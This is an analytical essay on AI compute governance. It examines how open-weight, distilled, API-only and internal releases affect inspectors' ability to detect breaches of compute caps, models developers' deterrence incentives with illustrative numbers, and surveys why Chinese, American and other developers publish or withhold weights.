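Reporting rules can also miss relevant clusters. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second. The 20,000-chip cluster described above has a peak of 2 × 10^19, a fifth of that threshold, but it could exceed the draft agreement's cap in two days.

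In another check from the Joint Research Centre study, inspectors compare a model's performance with its declared compute and treat unusually strong performance as a reason to investigate. They can run this check on an API model by becoming customers, but for an internal model they would need the developer's cooperation or a leak. A developer that gives up API sales can therefore hide what its model can do as well as how large it is, which is the main extra secrecy it gains.

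A model kept inside a company doesn't necessarily escape regulation. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the EU AI Act may apply to models they never release publicly. A developer could then be legally required to give regulators documents, in confidence, about a model that its rivals can't examine.

### A small model with a large teacher

When a developer publishes only a distilled model, the 6ND formula gives the compute for training the student and leaves out the teacher's.

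A hypothetical example shows the size of the omission. Suppose a developer uses the illustrative cluster to train a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, which takes 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the teacher generated. For the student, the formula gives 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the teacher's training compute.

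Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the teacher used 4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate the trillion tokens that the student learned from, nearly as much as it took to train the student. If the developer kept only a tenth of the teacher's output, generating all of it took 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Regulators and researchers disagree about how much of the compute behind a distilled model to count. The European Commission's guidelines say that a developer distilling a model need not count the compute used to train the parent model, but must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples. The guidelines exempt public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. Under this wording, a developer could lower its count by publishing the text the parent model generated.

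The Joint Research Centre study recommends excluding the compute used to generate text that any developer could reuse, and counting a fixed teacher model's compute only when its output is specific to the model being trained. The study acknowledges that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting the teacher's training as well. For example, they point out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, it left out the cost of R1, another of its models, which it had used to improve V3 through distillation. They argue that if a law allowed such omissions, developers would move as much work as they could into the stages that aren't counted.

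| What the rule counts | Total for the example student | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Joint Research Centre study, for reusable text |
| Also all the text the teacher wrote, including discarded text | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP | European Commission, if the text isn't public |
| Also the teacher's training | 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP | Casper and colleagues |

The student falls under the EU's systemic-risk threshold by the first two counts and over it by the third.

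Counting the teacher's compute has drawbacks too. It could put a weak student in the same class as the most powerful models, and the Joint Research Centre study notes that there is no reliable way to measure how much of a helper model's compute carries over into the capabilities of the model it helps train. Casper and colleagues would exempt open models and data that a developer gets free from others, partly because the original compute is often impossible to trace. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months, to stop developers from publishing a half-finished model just to keep it out of the count.

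These differences matter most for laws that attach duties to a model. The draft agreement bans training runs, so the teacher's run would break it whether or not anyone counted that compute toward the student's total. Inspectors would want the student's weights as a lead to the hidden teacher. A student can carry traces of its teacher, and Li cites one method that detects distillation with over 94% accuracy from how a mixture-of-experts model assigns tokens to its experts. A match would suggest that a teacher exists, but it would not show how much compute was used to train the teacher.

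### Who already publishes only the smaller models

Large developers have for years published the weights of some models and kept others private. Google, for example, publishes Gemma's weights but not Gemini's. The largest Gemma models in Nikolić's tests have 27 billion parameters, and the lower bound for Gemini 3 Flash is 15 times that. Google presented Gemma 3 as a family of models that could run on phones, laptops or a single accelerator chip, which explains their small size but not why Google keeps Gemini closed.

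In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. It also announced a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it had used as a teacher. Meta did not publish Behemoth's weights at the time, and said the model was still in training.

Alibaba likewise published a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters but offered the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max only as a service. Nikolić's tests include both open Qwen3.5 models and the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. In August 2026, however, Alibaba published the weights of the model behind Qwen3.8-Max.

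Neither Google nor Meta mentioned inspection of weights in its explanation. Google and Alibaba sell access to models they have withheld, so ordinary commercial motives could account for their choices. The practice is still relevant to the hypothesis because several law-abiding companies already publish small models and withhold larger ones, so a developer that did this to draw attention away from an illegal large model would not stand out.

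The four release choices leave outsiders with different amounts to work with:

| Release choice | Model size | Training compute | Origin | Testing with later methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Exact total and active parameters | Estimate from parameters if the token count is known; also from chips | Direct comparison of weights | Possible indefinitely |
| Smaller distilled model | Exact for the student; unknown for the teacher | Student's as above; teacher's only from chips, power, staff or leaks | Student's weights, with possible traces of the teacher | Possible for the student only |
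| API-only service | Rough estimate or lower bound on total parameters; active parameters unknown | From chips, power, staff or leaks, with performance as a hint | Comparison of answers, especially shared errors | Only while the service runs, or on saved answers |
| Internal-only model | Unknown without a leak or an inspection | From chips, power, staff or leaks | Unknown without a leak or an inspection | Impossible without a leak or an inspection |

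## When would the risk of detection change a developer's choice?

Economists who study law enforcement start by assuming that a person breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, trace this approach to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and to an influential 1968 article by Gary Becker. The same comparison applies to a developer that has already trained a model above a legal compute cap and must decide how to release it.

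Each release choice brings the developer a benefit, B, and carries a probability, p, that someone discovers the violation. If that happens, the developer suffers a penalty, L. A developer that cares only about the average outcome picks the choice with the highest B − pL. The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Release choice | B | p | B − pL if L = 50 | L = 200 | L = 400 | L = 600 |
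|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 100 | 0.5 | 75 | 0 | −100 | −200 |
| Smaller distilled model | 85 | 0.35 | 67.5 | 15 | −55 | −125 |
| API-only service | 70 | 0.3 | 55 | 10 | −50 | −110 |
| Internal use only | 20 | 0.2 | 10 | −20 | −60 | −100 |

The developer publishes the full weights if the penalty, L, is below 100. It publishes only a distilled model if L is between 100 and 300, sells API access between 300 and 500, and keeps the model internal above 500. Each boundary is the difference in benefit between two neighboring options divided by the difference in their probability of discovery. For example, choosing the distilled model over the full weights gives up 15 units of benefit and lowers the chance of discovery by 15 percentage points, which is worthwhile if 0.15 × L exceeds 15, that is, if L exceeds 100.

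### Why only the added risk matters

Suppose inspectors obtain better chip records, which raise the chance of discovery by 20 percentage points whatever the developer releases. Every payoff falls by the same amount, 0.2 × L, so the boundaries stay at 100, 300 and 500 and the developer makes the same choice as before.

If better weight forensics raises p for the full weights from 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, releasing the full weights instead of a distilled model adds 45 percentage points of detection risk, up from 15. The first boundary then falls from 100 to about 33.

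Good monitoring elsewhere can shrink the detection risk that releasing weights adds, because it would catch some of the same violations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in a data centre's electricity use. The best concealment method the researchers found escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Suppose, optimistically, that such monitoring catches six violations in seven, and that on their own the full weights would expose 30% of violations and a distilled model's weights 10%. Without the monitoring, the gap between the two releases is 20 points, and the developer switches to a distilled release at a penalty of 75. With it, the weights matter only for the one violation in seven that the monitoring misses. If the two kinds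 of evidence are independent, the gap shrinks to about 3 points and the penalty at which the developer switches rises to 525.

The six-in-seven figure is optimistic because the detector identifies training, which may be lawful, and inspectors need power readings from the right building. Still, the calculation suggests that weight forensics would discourage publication most where other monitoring is weak.

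*Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes that a rational violator takes the route on which it is least likely to get caught, and sets aside practical reasons for taking more risk. In the example, the safest route is internal use, but the developer would give up 80 of its 100 units of benefit, so it chooses that route only when the penalty is very large.

### The earlier choice to break the cap

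The analysis so far assumes that the developer has already broken the rule. Once the penalty passes about 243, every choice has a negative payoff. A developer that foresaw this before training, and could get a payoff of zero by not training, would not train the model. The ranges for API-only service and internal use therefore describe a developer that has already broken the rule and now faces a higher penalty than it expected.

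Most developers would have a better option than abandoning the project. Suppose this one could train a smaller, lawful model and gain 60 units from publishing its weights. With the original probabilities, it breaks the cap and publishes the full weights if the penalty is below 80 units, and complies with the cap if the penalty is higher. Breaking the cap and publishing only a distilled model is never its best choice.

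If p for the full weights returns to 0.8, the developer breaks the cap and publishes the full weights only if the penalty is below 33. Between 33 and 71 it breaks the cap and publishes a distilled model, and above 71 it complies. Better forensics therefore prevents the violation for penalties between 71 and 80. Between 33 and 71, the violation still happens and the public loses access to the full weights. Which effect is larger in practice depends on how many developers face penalties in each range.

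*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a similar choice for two countries that have agreed to limit AI development. A country that cheats by advancing in secret needs a window of w months before its lead is secure. If inspectors make m findings a month on average, the chance that they catch it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and a country that is caught returns to an open race with its rival. In the paper's numbers, the country that is behind has a 12-month window, and a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. That takes one finding every 31 months on average. Deterrence at this level is fragile, because a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that to 10% within the same window would take about six times as many findings.

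Publishing weights could raise the chance of detection past such a threshold without preventing cheating. Suppose a country that hides its model can expect 0.025 findings a month, and that publishing the weights would add another 0.01. Its chance of detection within a year is 26% if it hides the model and 34% if it publishes. A cheater would hide the model, and a 26% chance of detection is too low to deter cheating.

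### False accusations

Inspectors may wrongly accuse a compliant developer. Suppose this happens to 2% of compliant developers that publish full weights and 1.5% of those that publish distilled models. With the same benefits as before, a compliant developer switches to a distilled model only if the penalty for a false accusation exceeds 15 / 0.005 = 3,000. At a penalty of 200, good forensics with few false positives therefore leads a violator to publish a distilled model, while a compliant developer still publishes the full weights.

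Poor forensics discourages both compliant developers and violators from publishing full weights. If inspectors wrongly accuse 20% of compliant developers that publish full weights and 5% of those that publish distilled models, the boundary for compliant developers drops to 100, the same as for violators in the original example. Outsiders could then learn nothing from a developer's decision to withhold its full weights, because compliant developers and violators would make the same choice.

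An average error rate can also hide differences in risk between developers. Suppose all the false accusations in the first case, at 2% and 1.5%, fall on the tenth of developers with the most efficient training methods, whose models look too capable for their declared compute. Their rates are then 20% and 15%, and their boundary is 300 instead of 3,000, while the other nine-tenths face no risk of false accusation. Kaplow (2012) finds in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* that mistaken penalties tend to discourage useful activity more when the risk falls on a small group than when many people share it.

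False accusations weaken deterrence as well. Polinsky and Shavell let inspectors make two kinds of mistake once they have singled someone out: they clear a violator with probability a, or convict an innocent party with probability c. Breaking the rule then pays if

gain > p × (1 − a − c) × L

In this condition, both mistakes reduce the expected penalty that a developer avoids by obeying the rule. The first lowers the expected penalty for violating the rule, and the second raises the expected penalty for complying. If p is 0.5, a is 0.2 and c is 0.1, the threat is equivalent to a 35% chance of a penalty with no mistakes.

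Inspectors can reduce false accusations by demanding stronger evidence, but they then miss more violations. In Kaplow's analysis, a government sets the evidence threshold alongside the penalty and the amount of inspection, and the analysis favours a high penalty with a demanding standard of proof. Suppose requiring stronger evidence cuts a violator's added detection risk from 45 percentage points to 22.5, and a compliant developer's added risk of a false accusation from 2 percentage points to 0.5. If the penalty doubles, the violator's expected loss from publishing is unchanged and the compliant developer's is halved.

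Kaplow also shows why a count of false accusations can mislead. If 20 compliant developers publish and each faces a 5% risk of being falsely accused, the expected number of false accusations is one. A stricter standard of proof might lower the risk to 2%, and 80 compliant developers might then publish. The expected number would rise to 1.6 even though each developer faces a lower risk.

Malik (1990) found in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that when offenders can pay to avoid getting caught, the highest possible fine isn't always the best one, because avoidance is costly. Withholding weights is a form of avoidance, and in the original example the cheapest version costs 15 units. Raising the penalty from 90 to 200 moves the violator from releasing full weights to releasing a distilled model. The expected penalty therefore rises only from 45 to 70, and inspectors lose access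 to the weights they most want to examine.

### Could silence become suspicious?

The economics of disclosure suggests that scrutiny could instead increase the number of open releases. If a compliant developer can prove its compliance by publishing weights, developers that don't publish will look guilty.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the logic with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or make a vague statement, but may not lie. If the seller says that the box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number.

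Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable.

According to this argument, developers far below a compute cap publish first to show how little compute they used. This makes the remaining developers look suspicious, so those slightly closer to the cap publish too, and this continues until only violators are silent. Economists call this unraveling.

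In the decision model, withholding weights is riskier for a developer when it draws suspicion. If inspectors investigate every developer that publishes only a distilled model, and a violator's chance of discovery rises from 35% to 50% as a result, the violator no longer gains anything by withholding the full weights. A compliant developer might face a 4% risk of false accusation if it doesn't publish and a 2% risk if it does. It would then publish regardless of the size of the penalty.

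Unraveling needs strong assumptions and is often incomplete. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, including costless disclosure and a single, well-defined measure of quality. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) gives the example of nutrition labels. Makers of healthier foods tend to adopt them, while other makers often do not. Several of the eight assumptions look doubtful for AI models.

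Developers have many innocent reasons for secrecy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found them most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers changed the indicators and the set of companies. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30. The Israeli company AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute in 2024, below even the 10^24 cap in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, but gave no figure in 2025.

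Silence this common is weak evidence of a violation. Suppose one developer in 20 violates the cap and every violator stays silent. If 70% of compliant developers are also silent, the chance that a silent developer is a violator is 7%. If only 5% of compliant developers are silent, the chance is 51%. An agreement could reduce silence among compliant developers by making disclosure normal, but most of them would be silent at the start.

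To prove how much compute it used, a developer would also have to reveal some of what *Training Witnesses* (2026) lists as missing from an open-weight release, such as the training procedure and settings, and its rivals might learn from it. Dranove and Jin cite earlier work showing that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some level of quality disclose. The cost can keep compliant developers silent too. If full proof costs a compliant developer 10 units and removes a 4% risk of a false accusation, it is worth providing only when the penalty exceeds 250 units.

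A developer may also worry about setting a precedent. Dranove and Jin describe sellers who have good results now but don't disclose them because buyers might then expect disclosure later, when the results are worse. A developer that publishes one model's training logs would have to explain itself if it withheld the next model's.

Ambiguous evidence weakens the argument further, because a compliant developer that publishes may still look guilty. In theory, however, noise can also increase disclosure. In the model of company reporting in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), companies disclose more often when readers sometimes misinterpret their reports than when readers make no errors, and disclosure can rise or fall as uncertainty grows. That model concerns how readers value a company. Errors could matter more under an arms-control agreement, because an inspector's misreading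 could lead to sanctions, while an overly favourable reading brings a compliant developer no comparable reward.

The most serious problem is Milgrom's explicit assumption that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. Inspectors cannot tell whether a developer is withholding a model they have never heard of. A developer could earn trust by publishing a lawful model, and its silence about a secret one would arouse no suspicion.

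A government could punish withholding directly, but theory gives mixed predictions about whether this would increase disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses Dye's earlier finding that higher damages can reduce voluntary disclosure. In its own model, where a company decides over time when to disclose, stronger sanctions can increase disclosure.

### What else the simple model leaves out

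No one knows how large L would be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to enforce international AI agreements, covers detection but leaves open what response would deter violators. The penalty might also differ between release choices. Suppose governments impose a 25% higher penalty on a violator that tried to hide its model than on one that published it. At a basic penalty of 120, the violator in the original example would gain 40 from full weights and 32.5 from a distilled model, so it would publish the full weights. If the penalties were equal, the distilled model would be worth 43 and the violator would choose it instead.

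The developer would also have to guess p. Polinsky and Shavell point out that behaviour depends on the probability people perceive, which may be far from the true one. The two could differ widely for weight forensics, because its error rate is still unknown. A dramatic claim about a new method could discourage publication even if the method worked badly, while a method that intelligence agencies kept secret would have no deterrent effect.

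Under an international agreement, the penalty might fall on a state while the company receives most of the benefit. If sanctions cost the state 400 and the company only 50, the company prefers to publish the full weights. The state would prefer an API-only service, assuming that it values the benefits as the company does. Polinsky and Shavell argue that it doesn't matter who formally pays a fine if a principal and its agent can shift the cost between them by contract. A state could similarly pass the cost on by fining the company, or it could require permission to publish. If the state can't control the company, threatening the state with sanctions will have much less effect on what the company releases.

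Published weights can expose more than a broken compute cap. *TranScope* (2026) proposes that an auditor in a copyright dispute download an open model, run the disputed text through it and read the hardware counters on the auditor's own computer. The test is meant to provide supporting evidence that the model was trained on similar text, and it doesn't involve the developer. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. If publishing weights raised the chance of a loss that size by three percentage points, the developer's expected loss would rise by $45 million. But Anthropic's models are closed, so withholding weights doesn't remove the risk. A developer may also withhold weights to protect trade secrets in a model's design. Either motive could keep weights private even in a country with no compute cap.

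Publication can be riskier than it looks on the day of release because detection methods improve. Suppose the full weights carry a 50% chance of discovery now and better methods will add 30 points within five years, while a distilled model starts at 35% and gains 5 points. If the developer gives a penalty five years away 60% of the weight of one today, the expected penalties are 0.68 × L for the full weights and 0.38 × L for the distilled model. The value of L above which the developer would choose the distilled model falls from 100 to 50.

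How much a late penalty deters a violator depends on what the violator wants. A company that expects to sell models for decades could lose a great deal if an old violation were discovered. A state that wants a decisive lead may only need to escape detection for the 12 months in *Agreements Have a Clock*, and permanent evidence would then do little to deter it.

The example also assumes that publishing the full weights is the most valuable choice, which isn't true for many developers. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer that chooses how open to make its model. There, the regulatory penalty falls on closed models, the reverse of the situation here. Without regulation, developers tend to keep better models closed because a strong model can earn substantial subscription and licensing revenue. Even with regulation,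 a developer may keep its model closed and accept the penalty. If API access to the model in the example were worth 120 instead of 70, the developer would sell access rather than publish the weights even if publishing carried no penalty, so forensic scrutiny would not change its choice.

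## Why do Chinese and other developers publish weights, and why have some stopped?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. Many leading Chinese developers have published their weights since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. How much risk of detection they would accept depends on what they gain by publishing. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) proposes five possible explanations and notes that several may apply at once. For example, a company might publish to win customers, while officials allow it for diplomatic reasons.

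### Other companies' chips

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. That day Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models.

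American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a developer that publishes its weights can use computing capacity that other companies have built. He doesn't think the chip shortage fully explains the Chinese releases, but he says it makes publishing weights more attractive. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that a start-up with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. When other companies host Moonshot's models and answer users' queries, Moonshot has more capacity left for training.

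The drawback is that the host also collects the customer's money. Moonshot tries to recover some of it through its licence for K3. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max has a similar clause that applies above $50 million, as eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* explains. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has a standard permissive licence.

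Revenue shares of this kind allow a rough estimate of how large a penalty would have to be to deter a developer from publishing weights. Suppose outside hosts earn $300 million a year from a model and pay its developer 30%, or $90 million. If publishing the weights raises the chance of exposing a violation by five percentage points, the penalty must exceed $1.8 billion to outweigh one year of that income. The $300 million is invented, and the calculation ignores any API sales the developer loses to the hosts.

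Licence income may also make a developer easier to penalise. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that commercial agreements with American companies bring Moonshot much further within the reach of American law. A developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing abroad has little that a foreign government could cut off. One that depends on foreign contracts gains more from publishing but also has more to lose if someone discovers a violation.

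### Customers, staff and investors

Some customers want a model they can run on their own machines, because their data then never reaches the developer and nobody can withdraw the model. The risk of withdrawal became more obvious in the summer of 2026, when a brief ban cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out, however, that few teams could serve a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Most would benefit indirectly, because competing hosts push prices down and some promise to keep no customer data. Self-hosting also doesn't resolve doubts about a model's origins. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they can't fully examine. Better weight forensics might reassure such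 organisations, in which case an honest developer would gain something from scrutiny.

Developers also publish weights to attract programmers who will build on their models. A programmer who has adapted a Qwen model to a task would have to repeat some of that work to switch to another model family. Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud platform, including to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa, so a free download can lead to a paid service.

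New companies use open releases to get noticed. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) argues that popular open models help these companies attract talent, capital and customers. One of her examples is MiniMax, which raised $619 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange and whose share price doubled on the first day of trading in January 2026. She takes this as a sign that investors have confidence in China's open ecosystem. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gives a much less favorable account, describing underwhelming valuations and rushed share sales. MiniMax's share price also doesn't show how much of the company's value came from publishing weights.

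### Who counted the downloads

Most adoption figures come from Hugging Face, but different groups count different things.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked only language models, about 1,500 of them, found that total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 the Chinese total was 1.15 billion, of which Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41%. According to The Decoder, the Stanford policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) put the Chinese share for an earlier period at 17.1%, against 15.8% for American developers.

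| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | China 1.15 billion; US 723 million; Europe 163 million |
| Hugging Face | Downloads on its site over the past year, as of March 2026 | China 41% |
| Meinhardt and colleagues | Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | China 17.1%; US 15.8% |
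| Luong, for the US-China Commission | Ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face, November to December 2025 | Seven Chinese |
| Luong, using Epoch AI's database | Open models released by 2025 | China 337; US 622 |
| Alibaba | Qwen downloads from Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site, as of August 2026 | More than 3 billion |

Part of the gap between 41% and 17.1% may come from which downloads are counted in the total. About half of all downloads on the site are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country, and a study can include or exclude these. The two figures also cover different periods.

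Alibaba's own figure of 3 billion downloads needs more caution. Rai compares it with Hugging Face's 2026 counts for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million), but Alibaba's total also includes downloads from ModelScope. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen had 154 million downloads in February 2026. At that pace, their count of total Qwen downloads would have reached about 1.8 billion by mid-August. The rest of the 3 billion would have to come from faster growth, ModelScope or models they don't track. Alibaba also counts over 300,000 models derived from Qwen, while Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448.

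Downloads are a weak measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people adds one. OpenRouter measures how much text models process, and the Chinese share of open-model use there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. That supports the general trend, although OpenRouter's customers may not be typical.

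Lambert and Brand found that about three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A developer that chose the distilled release in the decision model, and kept its largest model private, could therefore keep most of its download count. It would lose more of the attention that comes with a top-ranked model than of its downloads. It would also lose the outside capacity that Moonshot needed, because other companies can't host a model whose weights they don't have.

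Developers that publish only small models could still be exposed under the draft agreement, because a training run the length of Qwen3-8B's would exceed the agreement's cap. Many small models would still be well below the European threshold.

### What Beijing gains

China's president, Xi Jinping, urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He presented AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes over five years.

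Open weights give that appeal some substance, because a government can run a downloaded model on its own computers without a foreign supplier's permission. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites Singapore's government-backed AI programme, which built its latest regional model on Qwen, and Malaysia, which announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so its choice of examples is promotional.

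Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's open-weight strategy to the foreign expansion of Huawei, the telecommunications company. In her account, China gives away the weights and sells related products, which leaves buyers dependent on Chinese suppliers. Chips could become one of those products, because users of a popular model that runs well on Chinese chips have a reason to buy them. Hugging Face notes that Chinese developers now release open models with explicit support for Chinese-made chips, and that Alibaba has invested in chips for running such models in Chinese data centres.

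Sources disagree about how much the state pays for any of this. Luong describes subsidies for AI users, electricity discounts of up to 50% for data centres in some regions, and millions invested in open-source AI by local governments. ChinaTalk argues that officials praise open source but that money to support it hasn't arrived, and that the state puts far more into chips than into AI labs. The two accounts are partly compatible, since cheap electricity helps a company whether or not it publishes its weights. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that government support has played a substantial role but may not continue.

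Webster warns against reading Xi's speech as an unconditional endorsement of open weights. Xi next said that AI must be secure and controllable, and he closed by calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". The phrase about open source also predates today's language models, since it appeared in a 2017 government plan. In Webster's reading, Beijing gives openness and control equal emphasis and hasn't settled how to balance them. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* likewise argues that the term "open source" is vague enough to let officials drop open models later.

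Because Beijing could stop a release, Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable, and he offers several reasons. He doubts that they fear dissidents using open models, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to organise. He is more worried about cyberattacks, but an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model, and China was already vulnerable to sabotage and espionage. A laboratory demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen might change officials' minds, though they could respond with safeguards short of a ban. Chinese models are also roughly six months behind the best American ones, so officials may expect new dangers to appear in the United States first.

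When Moonshot publishes weights, it gets hosts for its models and licence fees, while Beijing gets influence abroad and a reputation for sharing, which would suffer if a published model exposed a breach of an international agreement. If Beijing forbade a release to avoid this, outsiders would probably hear a general explanation about security.

### The spring closures and the August reversal

In spring 2026 two leading Chinese developers kept new models proprietary. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own cloud, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk attributes the decisions to a need for revenue. Open releases had brought attention but not enough income to pay for larger computing clusters, and Chinese developers had far less investment to draw on than American ones. By ChinaTalk's figures, investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into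 MiniMax and Z.ai and about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic.

Webster also thinks Alibaba most likely made its choice for business reasons. Alibaba is a large cloud provider, with more hardware for serving users than a start-up has and other services to sell them. The same reasoning fits Tencent and Baidu, which ChinaTalk says sold their flagship language models through their own services and kept the weights private. It fits Z.ai less well because Z.ai has no comparable cloud business. The shortage of money is a better explanation in Z.ai's case.

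Alibaba then changed course, releasing Qwen3.8-Max through its API on 2 August and publishing the weights on 13 August, according to Lv (2026) in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. This went further than undoing the spring decision. Alibaba had published many smaller models since 2023 but had always kept its Max models behind an API, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*.

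While Alibaba held back its best models, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns leading the open-weight rankings. Yicai Global links Alibaba's decision to rivals winning market share with cheap open models. The new kind of licence also made publication more profitable, since Alibaba could ask large hosts for payment.

Politics may have contributed to Alibaba's decision to publish the weights of Qwen3.8. Alibaba previewed the model at the same Shanghai conference where Xi praised open source, and by the end of July had announced that it would publish the weights. It had both political and commercial reasons to do so, and the timing doesn't show how much each mattered.

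Fear of forensic scrutiny does not explain this sequence well. Published weights became no harder to examine between spring and August, and methods for studying them kept improving. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was also much larger than Alibaba's earlier open models, so examiners had more reason to suspect that it used a large amount of training compute. If fear of exposure had driven the spring closures, Alibaba should have been more reluctant to publish Qwen3.8-Max than Qwen3.6-Plus. Moonshot went further, publishing a technical report and some of its training infrastructure along with K3.

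But neither company faced a penalty for using too much compute. L in the decision model was therefore close to zero, and even a large increase in the chance of detection would barely have raised their expected loss. The August releases show that the benefits of publishing can outweigh the risks when no agreement is in force, but not how Alibaba would have behaved if the same model had broken a compute cap.

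### Meta's change of course and other American releases

Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023. Luong cites reports that by the second half of 2025 Meta was considering keeping its next flagship, code-named Avocado, proprietary. One report linked the plan to direct competition with OpenAI. Lv reported that in August 2026 Meta published a model called Muse Glimmer and said it planned to publish the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. Until then, Meta had been selling or using its strongest model without sharing its weights, much as Alibaba had.

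By Lambert and Brand's figures, the share of newly published derivative models that used a Meta model as their base fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, by which time Qwen's share had reached 69%. Meta released few models in the last year of that period and Qwen released many, so the decline reflects weaker competition from Meta as well as any retreat from openness. Still, a developer that stops publishing can expect programmers to move elsewhere quickly. Hugging Face finds that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

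Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an open letter titled "The Future is Open" that strict American limits on data use and model training put the country's AI labs at a disadvantage, and that simply banning foreign open models would not solve the problem. His complaint was about the rules for training a model, not what outsiders might later learn from its weights.

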